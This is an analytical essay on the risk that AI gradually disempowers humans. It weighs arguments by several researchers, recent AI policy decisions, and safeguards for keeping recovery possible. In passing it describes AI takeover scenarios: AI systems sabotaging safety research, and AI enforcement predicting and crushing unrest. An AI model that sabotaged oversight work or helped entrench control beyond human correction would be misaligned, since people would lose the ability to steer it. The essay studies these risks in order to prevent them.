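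People may even react to AI that doesn't exist yet. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", meaning a break in how society behaves that is caused by the expectation of a technological singularity (the point at which AI advances beyond human control or comprehension). A forecast that AI will take away people's influence could prevent itself from coming true if it frightened them into acting. This is the opposite of a bank run, where a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail because everyone withdraws their money.

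This is a weakness in any prediction that simply extends present trends, but expectations can speed up a trend as well as slow it. A government that expects very powerful AI may try to build it before its rivals do. Jedlička accepts this, and adds that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order for decades. He uses his mechanisms to describe a wider range of possible futures and doesn't predict which will occur.

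### Two decisions in 2026

In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI, Education Week reported. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and the moratorium in Los Angeles covers all students. Both districts could refuse a popular technology because public schools don't go bankrupt when a rival adopts it. But students can still use AI at home, and the bans do little to change how AI develops.

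A US rule that came into force on 19 November could have a larger effect. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using foreign data centres to rent Nvidia chips they couldn't import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

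If that forecast is right, the rule passes the steering test, because officials chose to slow Chinese AI and it slows down as a result. The rule also shows that chips give governments an unusually good way to control AI, since developers need huge numbers of them and only a few companies can make the best ones. But slowing a rival to stay ahead doesn't show that officials could slow their own country's AI development, which people would need to be able to do to escape the competition in premise 2.

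### Dealing with problems as they arise

Davidson argues that people can probably wait to deal with gradual disempowerment until it begins. A sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but if people lost influence gradually, they would see how it was happening while they could still act. They would also have more capable AI to help them. And if everyone were losing influence, including presidents and chief executives, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it.

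He also doubts that AI would keep serving people badly without trying to seize power, as the scenario requires. Developers could set millions of AI systems to work on the problem for years. If those systems were trustworthy enough to make progress, later systems would be better still. If they sabotaged the work instead, people would face the more familiar danger of a takeover.

This argument is strong when the harm is obvious, but weaker when people have trouble noticing that they have lost influence. In the earlier coin-flip model, when the difference people make falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance that they get what they choose falls from 95% to 75%. Over ten national elections, or about 40 years, the expected number of disappointments rises only from 0.5 to 2.5, which most voters would blame on bad luck or bad politicians. Researchers who tracked hundreds of government decisions a year could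 detect the same change much sooner, so Davidson's advice to wait is safer if someone starts measuring now.

Noticing the problem might not be enough either. Critics in the same discussion pointed out that leaders already ignore good advisers and appoint bad ones. Rivals who would all gain from cooperating can fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Some leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for giving up control of their AI systems afterwards.

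Davidson tried to write the most plausible story in which nobody stops the process. In it, about 20 companies and several blocs of countries compete. People who profit from handing over control come to believe that doing so is right, and prefer AI that doesn't contradict them. The elites number in the hundreds, distrust one another and don't expect to die, so none has a strong selfish reason to give way. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely.

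Another criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues are too optimistic in assuming that institutions now serve people fairly well. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions. After accounting for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent effect on the outcomes. If they were right, average Americans have less influence to lose than the scenario supposes, but also weaker means of defending it.

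Later work makes this look less bleak. J. Alexander Branham and co-authors (2017) found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the same questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. But the middle class can get the policies it wants without having influenced them, as in the example of laws that match the polls. The capacity for resistance that premise 4 denies may therefore be smaller than it looks, even before AI reduces it.

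### Low influence and permanent loss

Premise 5 needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will lose it permanently. Poland's neighbours, for example, divided up the last of its territory in 1795, and there was no Polish state until the country regained independence in 1918. Poles had little say over their government in 1850, but an observer would have been wrong to conclude that they never would. Conversely, a government might control everything today but be about to install an AI system that nobody could ever remove.

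Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if people haven't regained influence by some date, that doesn't show the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that it is has to explain why every realistic way of regaining influence would remain unavailable.

Premise 5 is hard to establish because even a small yearly chance of recovery, if it lasts, makes permanent loss very unlikely. If people had a 1% chance of regaining their influence each year, their chance of still being without it would be 37% after 100 years and less than 1% after 500. But if the yearly chance began at 1% and halved every 20 years, people would have about a 75% chance of never recovering. Premise 5 therefore depends less on how hard recovery is at first than on whether it keeps getting harder.

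### What could block recovery

Lost skills are one reason people might not regain influence. Sahoo describes governments that spend their money and assign their best analysts to whatever crisis is most visible. They keep pulling experts on slow, long-term dangers away to deal with emergencies, and those experts eventually leave. Once expertise falls below a certain threshold, rebuilding it would mean taking money from crisis response and from AI systems that achieve more per dollar in the short run, so no institution invests in it. By then, a procedure for challenging AI decisions wouldn't help, because nobody would know enough to use it.

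Sahoo's threshold is a modelling assumption, and institutions have sometimes recovered lost skills. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material in some nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more, few of the people who understood the process were left. It did restart production, after years of work and tens of millions of dollars. AI that had taken over a skill might also be able to teach it. To steer society, people would need to understand the old work well enough to choose between AI systems and tell whether the systems had followed their instructions, but they wouldn't need to do all of that work again.

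Dependence is a more serious obstacle. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical ability to switch an AI system off, yet find it almost impossible to do so because nothing else can run its essential services. A hospital could do without an AI scheduler for a day, but a country whose food distribution relied on AI might not survive a month without it. A threat to switch everything off would then hardly be credible, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Dependence on AI in general is less dangerous if people can replace one system with another, just as a city that needs water can still change its water company.

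Losing wages would also make other losses harder to reverse. Someone who can still work may recover from losing their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension may not. The same is true of whole populations. Workers won the vote partly because factories and armies needed them, and even Poland's recovery followed a war in which the empires that ruled it ran out of willing soldiers. Past recoveries are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the people who regained influence nearly always passed the withdrawal test.

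Enforcement by AI would probably be the most effective barrier to resistance. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Police and soldiers were ready to stop them but held back, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Machines that carried out every order would also remove the chance that the forces sent to stop a protest would hold back. If a few rulers gave those orders, they or their heirs might one day relent. Permanent irrelevance is most plausible if the enforcement systems protect arrangements that nobody can change, not even the people officially in charge.

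### Keeping recovery possible

People would have to prepare for recovery before they needed it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure, working alternatives to important AI systems, and the right to challenge decisions. They warn that several safeguards are no better than one if they all fail together. For example, a backup that runs on the same model as the main system may make the same mistake.

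An alternative also has to work in practice. The US Navy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars about a decade after stopping, in case satellite navigation failed. A benefits office could similarly process claims without its usual AI system for one day a year, and a ministry could practise moving its work to another company's model. If these exercises took longer or went worse each year, that would be direct evidence that recovery was becoming harder.

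Sahoo proposes stronger protections. Only a supermajority could cut budgets for long-term work, and people would have to deliberate on some major decisions themselves to stay in practice, even if AI would decide faster or better. Sahoo also suggests limiting corporate political speech and the flow of money between domains, so that a loss of influence in the economy doesn't spread to politics. In the earlier calculation, these limits would bring *a* closer to zero. But depending on which connections they cut, they could make it harder for people to use politics to repair the economy.

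All of these safeguards cost something, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the harder firms and governments will try to get round it. They therefore see such limits mostly as stopgaps that need international agreement. How long a safeguard can last depends on whether it takes a fixed share of income or slows growth. A country that spends 2% of its income each year on backup systems and training stays 2% poorer than its rival. A country whose safeguards reduce its growth from 5.5% to 5% a year is about a fifth poorer after 50 years, and the gap keeps widening. Reserve staff, drills and spare infrastructure mostly take a fixed share of income. Requiring human approval for every step of research could easily slow growth, so a country under competitive pressure would probably abandon that requirement first.
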